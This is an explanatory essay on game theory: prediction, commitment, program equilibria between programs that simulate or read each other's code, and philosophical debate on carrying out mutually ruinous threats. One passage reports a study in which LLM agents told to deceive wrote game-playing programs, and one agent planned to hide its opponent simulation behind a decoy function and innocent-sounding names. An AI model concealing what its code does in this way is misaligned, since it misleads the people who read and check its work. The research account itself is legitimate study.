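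There are 78 structurally distinct games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. According to Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, six of them, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox. He proposed to escape it by changing the rules so that, after their first choices, the players can keep moving and countermoving until neither wants to go on. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that there is no escape in normal games, where the players choose their strategies and the game ends. The two positions are compatible, because Brams's solution replaces the game in which the paradox arises.

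The predictions don't have to be perfect for the opponent to gain by driving on. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) analysed a predictor who is right with probability p and always acts on the prediction. The same method applied to Chicken gives the opponent an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p) from driving on and 2p + 3(1 − p) from swerving, so she drives on whenever p is above one half. If a crash were worth −100 to her instead of 1, p would have to be above about 0.98.

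Brams and Kilgour's own example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which several analysts have modelled as Chicken. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles or keep them, and the United States could maintain a naval blockade or launch an air strike. If this had been Chicken and the Soviets had known that the United States predicted well, they could have kept the missiles and relied on it to avoid a war. Brams and Kilgour argue that the United States preferred an air strike if the missiles stayed and a blockade if they went. On their account, punishing defiance was already its best reply, so like Alice it needed no commitment. Part of their evidence is Robert Kennedy's statement that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. This is weak evidence, because a government playing Chicken would also have good reason to say that.

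Commitment reverses the result for a predictor who really is in Chicken, as it did in Slantchev's crisis between two states, which has the same structure. If he commits to driving straight no matter what he predicts, the opponent swerves and he gets a payoff of 4.

### Newcomb's predictor

A Gizmodo article describes an all-knowing alien that faces the reader first in Newcomb's problem and then in a game of Chicken, where its omniscience is a disadvantage. The alien predicts equally well in both games, but in Newcomb's problem it fills the second box by the same fixed rule as Armstrong's Omega, whereas in Chicken it picks the best response to what it knows the player will do.

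The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stated goals. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the literature on the problem generally takes the predictor's behaviour as given, whereas the simulator in their games is a player with interests of its own. Suppose the predictor wanted to keep its money and always chose its best reply. It would leave the second box empty even after predicting that the player would take only that box, since this would save it $1 million. A player who knew this would take both boxes and leave with the $1,000 in the first, however accurate the prediction. The rule in Newcomb's problem works because the player can rely on the predictor to pay out even when it would rather not, much as the countess can rely on a baron committed to copying her move.

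Newcomb's problem also shows that a threat based on prediction can work only if its target rejects the argument for taking both boxes. By the time the player chooses, the money is either in the second box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. The countess can reason in the same way if the baron acts on his simulation without waiting for her move. Whether he cooperates, defects or uses the bomb, she never does worse by defecting than by cooperating. If she follows this argument, she defects whatever his policy is, so he has no reason to threaten her.

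The baron can threaten the countess only if she treats his response as depending on her choice, as Armstrong's program for her does. Brams and Kilgour make a similar assumption when they model the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In their ranking of the outcomes, Iran does better by developing weapons whether or not Israel attacks, but it holds back if it thinks Israel will predict its choice correctly more than three quarters of the time. The baron doesn't need this assumption if he can wait to see what the countess does, because his response then really comes after her choice.

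### What prediction adds to a commitment

In Chicken and the commitment game, the player who commits doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. He can bind himself to a single action (driving on in Chicken, playing D in the commitment game) because it is what he wants to do if the other player gives way, and it also punishes a player who doesn't. In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, the baron shouldn't commit to using the bomb whatever the countess does, because using it after she has complied would ruin him for nothing.

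The table shows what the player with the option to simulate gets in each game, assuming that simulation is free, that this player always simulates, and that the other player knows this and knows of any commitment. The first column leaves out randomised equilibria and the equilibrium in which both the baron and the countess use their bombs.

| Game | Neither | Simulation and best replies | Commitment to one action | Simulation and commitment to a policy |
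|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment game | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 2 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust game (Alice) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Nuclear prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, a baron who simulates the countess and plays his best reply will defect whatever she does. She therefore defects, and each gets 1. If he instead commits to a single action, his best choice is to defect, which again gives him 1. He gets 5 only by both simulating and committing, because he has to respond differently depending on whether she cooperates or defects, and he has to be bound to those responses.

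The countess must also know about both his simulation and his commitment. If she knows that he can predict her but not that he has committed himself, she expects a best reply and defects in the hope of getting 1, and both end up with −100. If she knows his policy but thinks that he can't predict her choice, she has no reason to believe that cooperating will protect her, so she defects with the same result. A simulator who only makes best replies should instead keep his foresight secret, because an opponent in Chicken can exploit it only if she knows about it. If she doesn't, he simply makes the best reply to whatever she was going to do anyway.

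## Can two players simulate each other without running forever?

Armstrong's two programs avoid an endless loop only because they have different roles. If both programs simulate each other before choosing, they need another way to stop. The simplest is for each to occasionally choose without running the simulation. This works for two players but fails with three, and it can sustain a threat even more easily than cooperation.

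### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other players' source code and returns an action. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, traced the idea to about 1984 and thought others had reinvented it about three times since.

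Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the central concept its name. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz started from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma uses both facts:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
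    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Neither program runs the other, so there is no infinite regress.

Tennenholtz extended the result to every finite game. He proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least their minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them on average when each randomises independently. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games.

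The proof uses a longer version of the same program. It contains the agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. It compares every other program's text with its own. If they all match, it plays its agreed strategy, and if one differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted that program. That player then gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the agreement would have given them.

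### The dilemma with and without the bomb

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the baron can't hold the countess below her minimax payoff of 1, but he can do much better than she does because Tennenholtz's programs may randomise. Suppose they agree that she always cooperates and he cooperates one time in three. She averages 1, the same as she would get by defecting against a baron who defects in response. He averages 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 4⅓. The bomb lets him reduce her payoff from 1 to 0 and raise his own to 5.

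Once both players can choose Nuke, each has a minimax payoff of −100, and the theorem rules out almost no outcomes. The outcomes (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3) are all program equilibria. To get (5, 0), both players submit a program that checks whether the two submitted texts match. If they do, the baron defects and the countess cooperates. If they don't, the program nukes. When the baron submits this program, the countess gets 0 by submitting it too and −100 by submitting anything else. Reversing the roles gives her the 5, and a third version has both cooperate. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and if they submit different versions, both nuke and each gets −100.

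An agreement that depends on comparing the programs' texts is also fragile. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that one extra space would break it, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which expresses the same idea in another order. He also recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

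In the ordinary dilemma, two would-be cooperators each lose 2 if their programs don't match. With the bomb, the countess loses 100 from a mismatch even if she has given in. If she submits a program that always cooperates, she does what the baron wants, but his program nukes her because her program's text differs from its own. A sensible threatener needs a program that responds to what the target's program does, regardless of how it is written.

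### Acting without looking

Oesterheld described such a program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). For the prisoner's dilemma, it works like this:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one
    do what it does
```

When two copies meet, the first cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the second. The simulated copy faces the same choice, and so on. The chain reaches k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%. The innermost copy cooperates without running a simulation, the copy that simulated it cooperates in response, and this repeats back up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate, however long the chain is.

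A program that always defects gets 5 when its opponent doesn't simulate it, which happens with probability ε, and 1 when it does. Its average payoff is 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. Occasional defection is harder to deter, because a program that randomises may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. If it defects with a small probability q, it gains about 2q from its own defections and loses about 3(1 − ε)q because the other program sometimes sees a defection in the simulation and copies it. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if ε is at most one third.

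Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the repeated prisoner's dilemma strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program copies the opponent's move in a simulation instead of in the previous round. He turned other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and researchers call all these programs ε-grounded.

The baron can use the method for a threat:

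```
with probability ε:
    defect
otherwise:
    run the countess's program against this one
    if it cooperates: defect
    otherwise: nuke
```

If the countess cooperates, she gets 0, whatever her program looks like. If she always defects, she gets 1 when the baron's program skips the simulation and −100 when it doesn't. Her average is

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × (−100) = 101ε − 100,

which is below 0 whenever ε is below 100/101. Occasional defection again gives a slightly stricter limit, 99/100. The baron's program could skip the simulation 98 times out of 100 and still deter her, whereas the cooperative program has to look at least two times in three. The harsher punishment makes up for the rarer checks.

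This program is in equilibrium with a countess who always cooperates, since the baron can't get more than 5. Against a countess who refuses, it would set off the bomb with probability 1 − ε. Armstrong's baron compares his policies before adopting one and would leave her alone, but this program has only one policy.

Oesterheld's programs are robust in the sense that they respond to what the other program does, not to how it is written. But he told Filan that nobody had turned this intuition into a formal solution concept. It is also unclear how a robust program should treat small deviations, such as an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

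### Three players

The obvious extension to three players is to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show why this fails. Each simulation can now start two more, so for small ε the number of simulations tends to grow at every level. Let h be the probability that a program finishes. It finishes if it acts without looking, or if both of its simulations finish, so

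h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below one half, the smaller solution is the probability that the program finishes. With ε at 1%, the program finishes about one time in 99.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion. It even sustains cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish a defector by defecting too and needn't know who started it. Cooper and colleagues constructed another three-player game in which this does matter:

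| Player | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Cooperate | Every player gets 3 |
| 2 or 3 | Defect | The defector gets 8 |
| 1 | Cooperate | None |
| 1 | Punish player 2 | 3 moves from player 2 to player 3 |
| 1 | Punish player 3 | 3 moves from player 3 to player 2 |

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 can gain 5 by defecting. Player 3 can take away 3 of that by defecting in response, and player 1 can take away another 3, so they can deter player 2 only by acting together. But suppose player 1 simulates one opponent and sees player 2 defect. Player 2 may have been punishing a defection by player 3 seen in a nested simulation. Player 1 would then take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, the original defector. Cooper and colleagues show that no choice of simulation probabilities solves this.

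A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes an attempt to avoid nested simulation. Each program would cooperate only with opponents that are "nice", meaning that they don't try to exploit an opponent they believe will cooperate. The post's author couldn't get the idea to work.

Cooper and colleagues instead limit how deeply the simulations can nest. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.004, the program is at step 3. It simulates all the players at steps 0, 1 and 2 by giving them the same list with the first three, two or one numbers removed. A simulated program at step 0 acts immediately, and one at step 2 can only simulate steps 0 and 1. The nesting therefore can't go deeper than the original program's time step, however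 many players there are.

The program also receives a record of what each player did at each earlier step, much as in a repeated game. In the punishment game, player 1 can now punish whoever defected first, while players 2 and 3 cooperate until somebody defects. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q but faces an expected punishment of at least 6(1 − ε)q, so defecting leaves it worse off if ε is below one sixth.

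Running time is still a problem because the programs repeat many simulations. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite.

### Shared and private randomness

If all the programs read the same list of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues obtain a folk theorem as broad as Tennenholtz's, except for payoffs exactly at the minimax. The theorem includes outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices. If each program has a private list, the method still solves the punishment game, where the two punishments add up, but it fails in games where the punishers have to act at the same moment.

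In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects runs off with 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. Any two pirates can stop this by both hiring a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each, but a lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector. Defecting in return doesn't hurt pirate 1, because the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each.

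Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases the decision on a number so far down its list that it makes the same choice in every simulation another program runs. Each of the other two programs then finds a defection in its simulations with probability 3/4. They have separate lists, so both find one only 9/16 of the time. If they hire lawyers whenever they find one, pirate 1 still averages 10¾, which is better than 10. With a shared list, both would find a defection whenever pirate 1 was going to defect.

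Cooper and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond their program. Without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, unless they are allowed to retaliate by never finishing. Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can sustain it, so simulation is more robust but loses some outcomes that text matching can achieve. Exactly which equilibria simulation can achieve without shared randomness is an open question.

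The baron's threat doesn't run into this problem because he punishes alone. But even in a two-player game, one simulation may be too few. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player returns $4. If player 2 keeps everything a quarter of the time, player 1 sends the money with probability 3/4, and player 2 then keeps $3 on average. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore $2.25, while always returning $4 would earn only $2. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the expected payoff from keeping everything a quarter of the time falls to about $1.69.

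### Commitments that depend on commitments

Infinite regress can also arise without computer programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 lower than the other. Similarly, if one player in a prisoner's dilemma commits to match the second player's action and the second commits to do the opposite of the first, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

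In 1971, Nigel Howard proposed an earlier solution that ranks commitments in levels. Players at the lowest level choose actions, players at the next level choose rules for responding to actions, and so on. Armstrong's game uses the first two levels, with the countess choosing an action and the baron choosing a rule. Kalai and colleagues avoid levels by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place. In their divorce example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else, so there is always a definite outcome.

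A suitable set of such commitments gives a folk theorem for two players that covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's. In one example game, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, each gets 0. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. When the players randomise independently, the most they can both get on average is 3⅛, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. A fair lottery to decide who gives way would give each player an average of 5.

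The players can run this lottery without a referee. Each commitment contains a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. Either player can prevent rigging by picking their number uniformly at random, because the result is then uniformly random whatever the other picks. In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, a fair lottery between (5, 0) and (0, 5) would give each player 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation.

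Kalai and colleagues describe their commitments as voluntary because each player can decline to make one and choose an action instead. The option to decline protects the countess much less than it seems to, because their construction also lets each player choose a fallback action in case the other declines, and the baron can choose Nuke as his.

### Simulating the game together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device simulates the whole interaction and shows both players the result before they act, instead of each player simulating the other separately. With only one simulation of a prisoner's dilemma, both players would still defect, because players who have seen the simulation know that they are in the real game, where defecting can no longer influence the other's choice.

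The device therefore gives the simulated players access to the same device, so they can run simulations too, as can the players inside those simulations. To end the chain, the device has some probability, say 1%, of not running a requested simulation. A player who is about to act sees all the simulations nested below their own game but can't tell whether they are in a simulation that another pair of players is watching.

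Suppose both players cooperate until they see a defection and then always defect. A player considering defection has a 1% chance of being real and getting 5. Otherwise the player is simulated, and the players above will see the defection and defect too, which leaves the real player with 1. The average is 1.04, below the 3 from cooperating. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies.

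They note that the same strategy can support extortion. For example, one player could demand that the other accept being betrayed whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. They expect people to use such a device only if everyone does better with it than without it, because a player has to agree to be simulated. That safeguard is reasonable when refusing means playing the ordinary game, but it fails against a threatener who has already credibly committed to punishing refusal.

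Kovarik and colleagues contrast their approach with a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone threatens to torture simulated copies of a villain called Dr. Evil. Such a threat would not influence a player who cares only about the real world. Their approach works on that player too, because what the simulated players do affects the real outcome.

### Proofs instead of simulations

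A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that the two copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that a short enough proof exists.

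When DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this case in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked the result in Lean, a system for verifying proofs by computer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, and in their proof system the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

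In this match, DupocBot defects against an opponent that cooperates, because it can't find a short enough proof that the opponent will do so. Similarly, a threatener who used the bomb unless he could prove that the target would comply could destroy both players even though the target would have complied. If he used it only after proving that the target would refuse, he would avoid that mistake, but a target whose program was hard to analyse could then refuse safely. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, whereas running it is easy. Programs that rely on proofs and programs that rely on simulation can still cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld's program does what its opponent does, so playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

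### What language models wrote

People wrote all these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could write and understand such programs. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% of the time with almost every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Newer models have since outperformed all twelve.

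They then had agents, all based on Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each pairing played ten runs of ten matches, and between matches the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. None of the agents had anything like the baron's bomb.

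The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents could adapt to what had happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit for tat. The researchers used the average scores to model a population in which the more successful types spread. The agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established in the prisoner's dilemma.

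One deceptive agent came up with a simple form of opponent simulation for the Coin Game. It had noticed that its opponent always followed a greedy rule, so its program tried each possible move, worked out the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. Its written plan was to hide this behind a decoy function and innocent-sounding names, but the finished program left out the decoy, and anyone reading the code could see the simulation.

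In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner looked for a less fragile version of Tennenholtz's text matching. They asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, then paired programs it had written independently. Over ten runs of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt had suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat, and the programs could respond to each other's earlier moves. The high rate of cooperation may therefore be due more to the repeated rounds than to the programs reading each other's code.

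## Is it rational to carry out a threat that destroys both sides?

Suppose the baron adopts nuclear blackmail and the countess defects anyway. Using the bomb now gives him −100, cooperating gives him 0 and defecting gives him 1. He can't change her move, and there is no later game in which a reputation for ruthlessness would help him. If he picks the action with the best consequences, he defects instead of carrying out his threat.

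The objection to the baron's threat continues that the countess can model him, so she foresees that he will relent, and she defects. He can't bluff her, as an ordinary blackmailer might try to, because she can run his program. This is the reasoning behind subgame-perfect equilibrium, except that her model of him replaces the usual assumption that the players know each other to be rational.

Armstrong replies that a baron whose threat works never has to carry it out. As one of his commenters complained, this assumes that the baron has committed to the threat. According to the objection, a rational baron can't make that commitment.

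Philosophers argued about this in the 1970s and 1980s, with nuclear retaliation as their standard example. They mostly agreed that threatening to retaliate could be useful even though retaliating could be pointless. They disagreed about whether to judge the act of punishing, the intention to punish, the disposition behind it or the policy it belongs to.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will very probably work if the nation means it, but the other side would probably find out about a bluff. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The harm the nation threatens is at most about as great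 as the harm it hopes to prevent. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and derives three paradoxes from it.

The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. People usually intend to do something because they see a reason to do it, so the intention and the act are good or bad together. But a deterrent intention influences other people whether or not anyone acts on it, and if it succeeds, the occasion for acting on it never comes. Kavka describes an intention as the end of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, the act intended. With deterrence, these two acts can be judged differently.

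The second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, even though forming it would be right. Rationally intending to do something involves being disposed to do it because of the reasons one sees for doing it. An agent who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating can vow to retaliate, but he is only trying to form the intention. Kavka was writing about moral reasons, but the argument also applies to the baron's self-interest, because he knows that using the bomb after a refusal would leave him 101 worse off than defecting.

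The agent's remaining option is to corrupt himself, which is Kavka's third paradox. He could begin a process, such as re-education, that would make him willing to retaliate. Strategists had already discussed handing the decision to a machine or to people known to be eager to punish, and Kavka added the option of handing it to the threatener's own altered future self. A baron who came to prefer death to being defied would have a credible threat. But his payoffs would differ from those in Armstrong's table, so his case would not show that the original baron could rationally use the bomb.

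The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, treats forming the intention now and retaliating later as two acts and judges them separately. He argues that it can be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior", and that one can consistently approve of the commitment and condemn the behaviour. He adds that if deterrence fails, the first act may unfortunately cause the second.

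In a footnote, Lewis raises a difficulty for his own view. An intention seems to be partly a desire, so if you give yourself the intention to retaliate, you also give yourself some desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy one of your desires, which would make it instrumentally rational. Lewis replies that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the implanted desire conflicts with the rest of what you want. For example, a baron who had talked himself into wanting revenge would satisfy that desire by retaliating, but he would lose everything else he cared about.

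### Can a rational intention make the act rational?

David Gauthier argued the opposite in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, also published in 1984. He thought if it was rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it was rational to act on it. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) credits him with doing perhaps more than anyone to challenge the dogma that it is always rational to maximise one's own expected utility.

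Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, restates the earlier argument before withdrawing it. The threatener estimates how likely the threat is to fail, weighs the benefit of success against the cost of failure, and makes the threat if the result is better than making none. In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability that the countess defects despite the threat. The baron gets 1 if he makes no threat and both defect, so threatening is worthwhile if

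(1 − p) × 5 + p × (−100) > 1,

which holds when p is below 4/105, or about 3.8%. At a 2% risk of refusal, for example, the threat is worth 2.9 to him on average. If she then refuses, he looks back at his calculation. As long as he still thinks that it was sound given what he knew, he uses the bomb.

Gauthier explains why he links the act to the intention when he discusses a later puzzle of Kavka's. A donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day. The donor is very good at reading intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thinks that drinking could not be rational, since by morning it would bring you only a day's illness. If so, a person who knows that they are rational can't form the intention and doesn't get the million.

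Gauthier thinks you should drink. He argues that being strapped to a couch all night with a timed dose of toxin running into your mouth would be worth it if it convinced the donor, and that making up your mind to drink would achieve the same thing with less discomfort. The countess resembles the donor, because she responds to what she can tell the baron will do. But the straps work by removing the choice, whereas a decision made at midnight leaves you free to change your mind at eight. The comparison shows that a firm resolve would be worth having, which Kavka could accept, but it doesn't show that a rational person could keep it.

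By 1994 Gauthier had found a flaw in his own argument. When a threat fails, the threatener learns that making it was a mistake, however reasonable it had seemed. Carrying it out would mean ignoring that knowledge. He therefore proposed that a player should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves them at least as well off as they would have expected to be without it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

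The test gives different answers for two of Armstrong's barons. The first has committed himself to copying the countess, and she cooperates. He gets 3 by keeping his word and would get 5 by breaking it, but he should keep it because without the commitment both would have defected and he would have got 1. The second has threatened to use the bomb, and she defects. He shouldn't carry out the threat, because doing so gives him −100, far less than the 1 he would have got without making it. Promises often pass this test because the other player has already cooperated by the time they come due, whereas threats generally fail it because they come due only if the other player hasn't cooperated.

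Even with promises, the new test can prevent a good bargain. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If they help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Promising to return the neighbour's help is therefore worth 6.4 to him on average, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise gives him 0 instead of 5, and because the test judges the commitment by how things turned out, he no longer has to keep it. The neighbour gets 9 by not helping, 10 if he helps and the farmer returns the help, and 0 if the farmer doesn't. Since the farmer will return the help only 80% of the time, helping is worth 8 to the neighbour, so he refuses. The farmer then gets 5 and the neighbour 9, when a promise kept regardless of luck would have given them 6.4 on average and 10.

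Gauthier's solution was to judge whole policies. Someone with a policy of making and honouring such promises can accept an occasional loss if the policy as a whole leaves them better off than having none. The same goes for some threats. For example, an incumbent might keep out two entrants by threatening a price war, gaining 1 each time, and then face a third and final entrant. Fighting this one costs it 2 compared with sharing the market. If it fights, it ends up exactly as well off as if it had never threatened anyone. By Gauthier's test it should therefore fight, although there is nobody left to deter, whereas by backward induction it should share.

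A rational agent could not sincerely make what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, even as part of a policy. If such a threat failed, it would bring "utter disaster" on the threatener, a loss greater than everything the policy had gained or might still gain. How this applies to the baron depends on the payoff for destruction. If it is −100, using the bomb leaves him 101 worse off than mutual defection, and each countess who gives in earns him an extra 4, so 26 successes would make up for one explosion. With Armstrong's original payoff of minus infinity, no number of successes would be enough, and this is closer to what Gauthier seems to have had in mind.

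In a later paper, MacIntosh says that Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly allowed both promises and threats, and his 1994 theory only promises. That fits Gauthier's treatment of single threats but omits the ones he readmitted as parts of a policy. Gauthier also conceded that his new theory doesn't always serve the agent's aims, because a rational person might be unable to make a sincere apocalyptic threat that would save them from serious misfortune. He had criticised the standard view of rationality for preventing people from living better lives, and his own view now had the same fault when it came to threats of mutual ruin.

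### Parfit's coconut

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins by separating threats from warnings. My saying that I will do something unless you comply is a warning if doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. A threat-fulfiller always carries out their threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores other people's. Parfit assumes that nobody can hide their dispositions, so people can see each other's dispositions roughly as Armstrong's players can see each other's source code.

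In his example, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and makes the other work as a slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave then escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, since the bomb's owner has no reason to threaten somebody who will certainly refuse. But one day the owner forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

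Parfit holds that becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, because it was very likely to end the slavery at little risk. But he holds that refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the person who refused and better for no one. He calls this rational irrationality. The same distinction applies to the owner of the bomb, who may have gained a great deal by becoming a threat-fulfiller but gains nothing by setting it off.

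Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, follows his attempts to defend this kind of view:

- On his early view, it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better. This implies that you should refuse the coconut and die.
- He then required that you still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. Parfit replies by supposing that being a threat-ignorer once saved your life and that a rescue party has just landed. The disposition has more than paid for itself, so on this view you should still refuse and die, minutes before you would have been free.
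- Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition is making your life go better now. You could then hand over the coconut. But you could also break a promise whenever nobody would find out, which Gauthier had set out to show was irrational.

The second reply also counts against Gauthier's defence of policies. The incumbent fights the last entrant because its policy has benefited it in the past, but it keeps those benefits whether or not it fights. Past benefits may seem a good reason to keep a promise to somebody who helped you, but they are a much weaker reason to start a ruinous fight.

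In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. But while it lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this would also be rational if it were always rational to act on a useful disposition. Parfit adds that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to act crazily to convince him. People might do better if they believed such acts were rational, but that doesn't show that the acts are rational. If the standard theory of self-interest is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, its advice about what to believe is no evidence.

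The table sets out the positions as they apply to a single threat of mutual ruin.

| | What is judged | Making the threat sincerely | Carrying it out after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Forming the intention and acting on it | Can be right, but a rational and good agent can't do it unchanged | Wrong |
| Lewis | Each act separately | Can be rational | Irrational |
| Gauthier in 1984 | The intention, and the act through it | Rational if the expected gain is positive | Rational |
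| Gauthier in 1994 | The whole course of action or policy | Irrational | Irrational |
| Parfit | The disposition and the act separately | Becoming a threat-fulfiller can be rational | Irrational |

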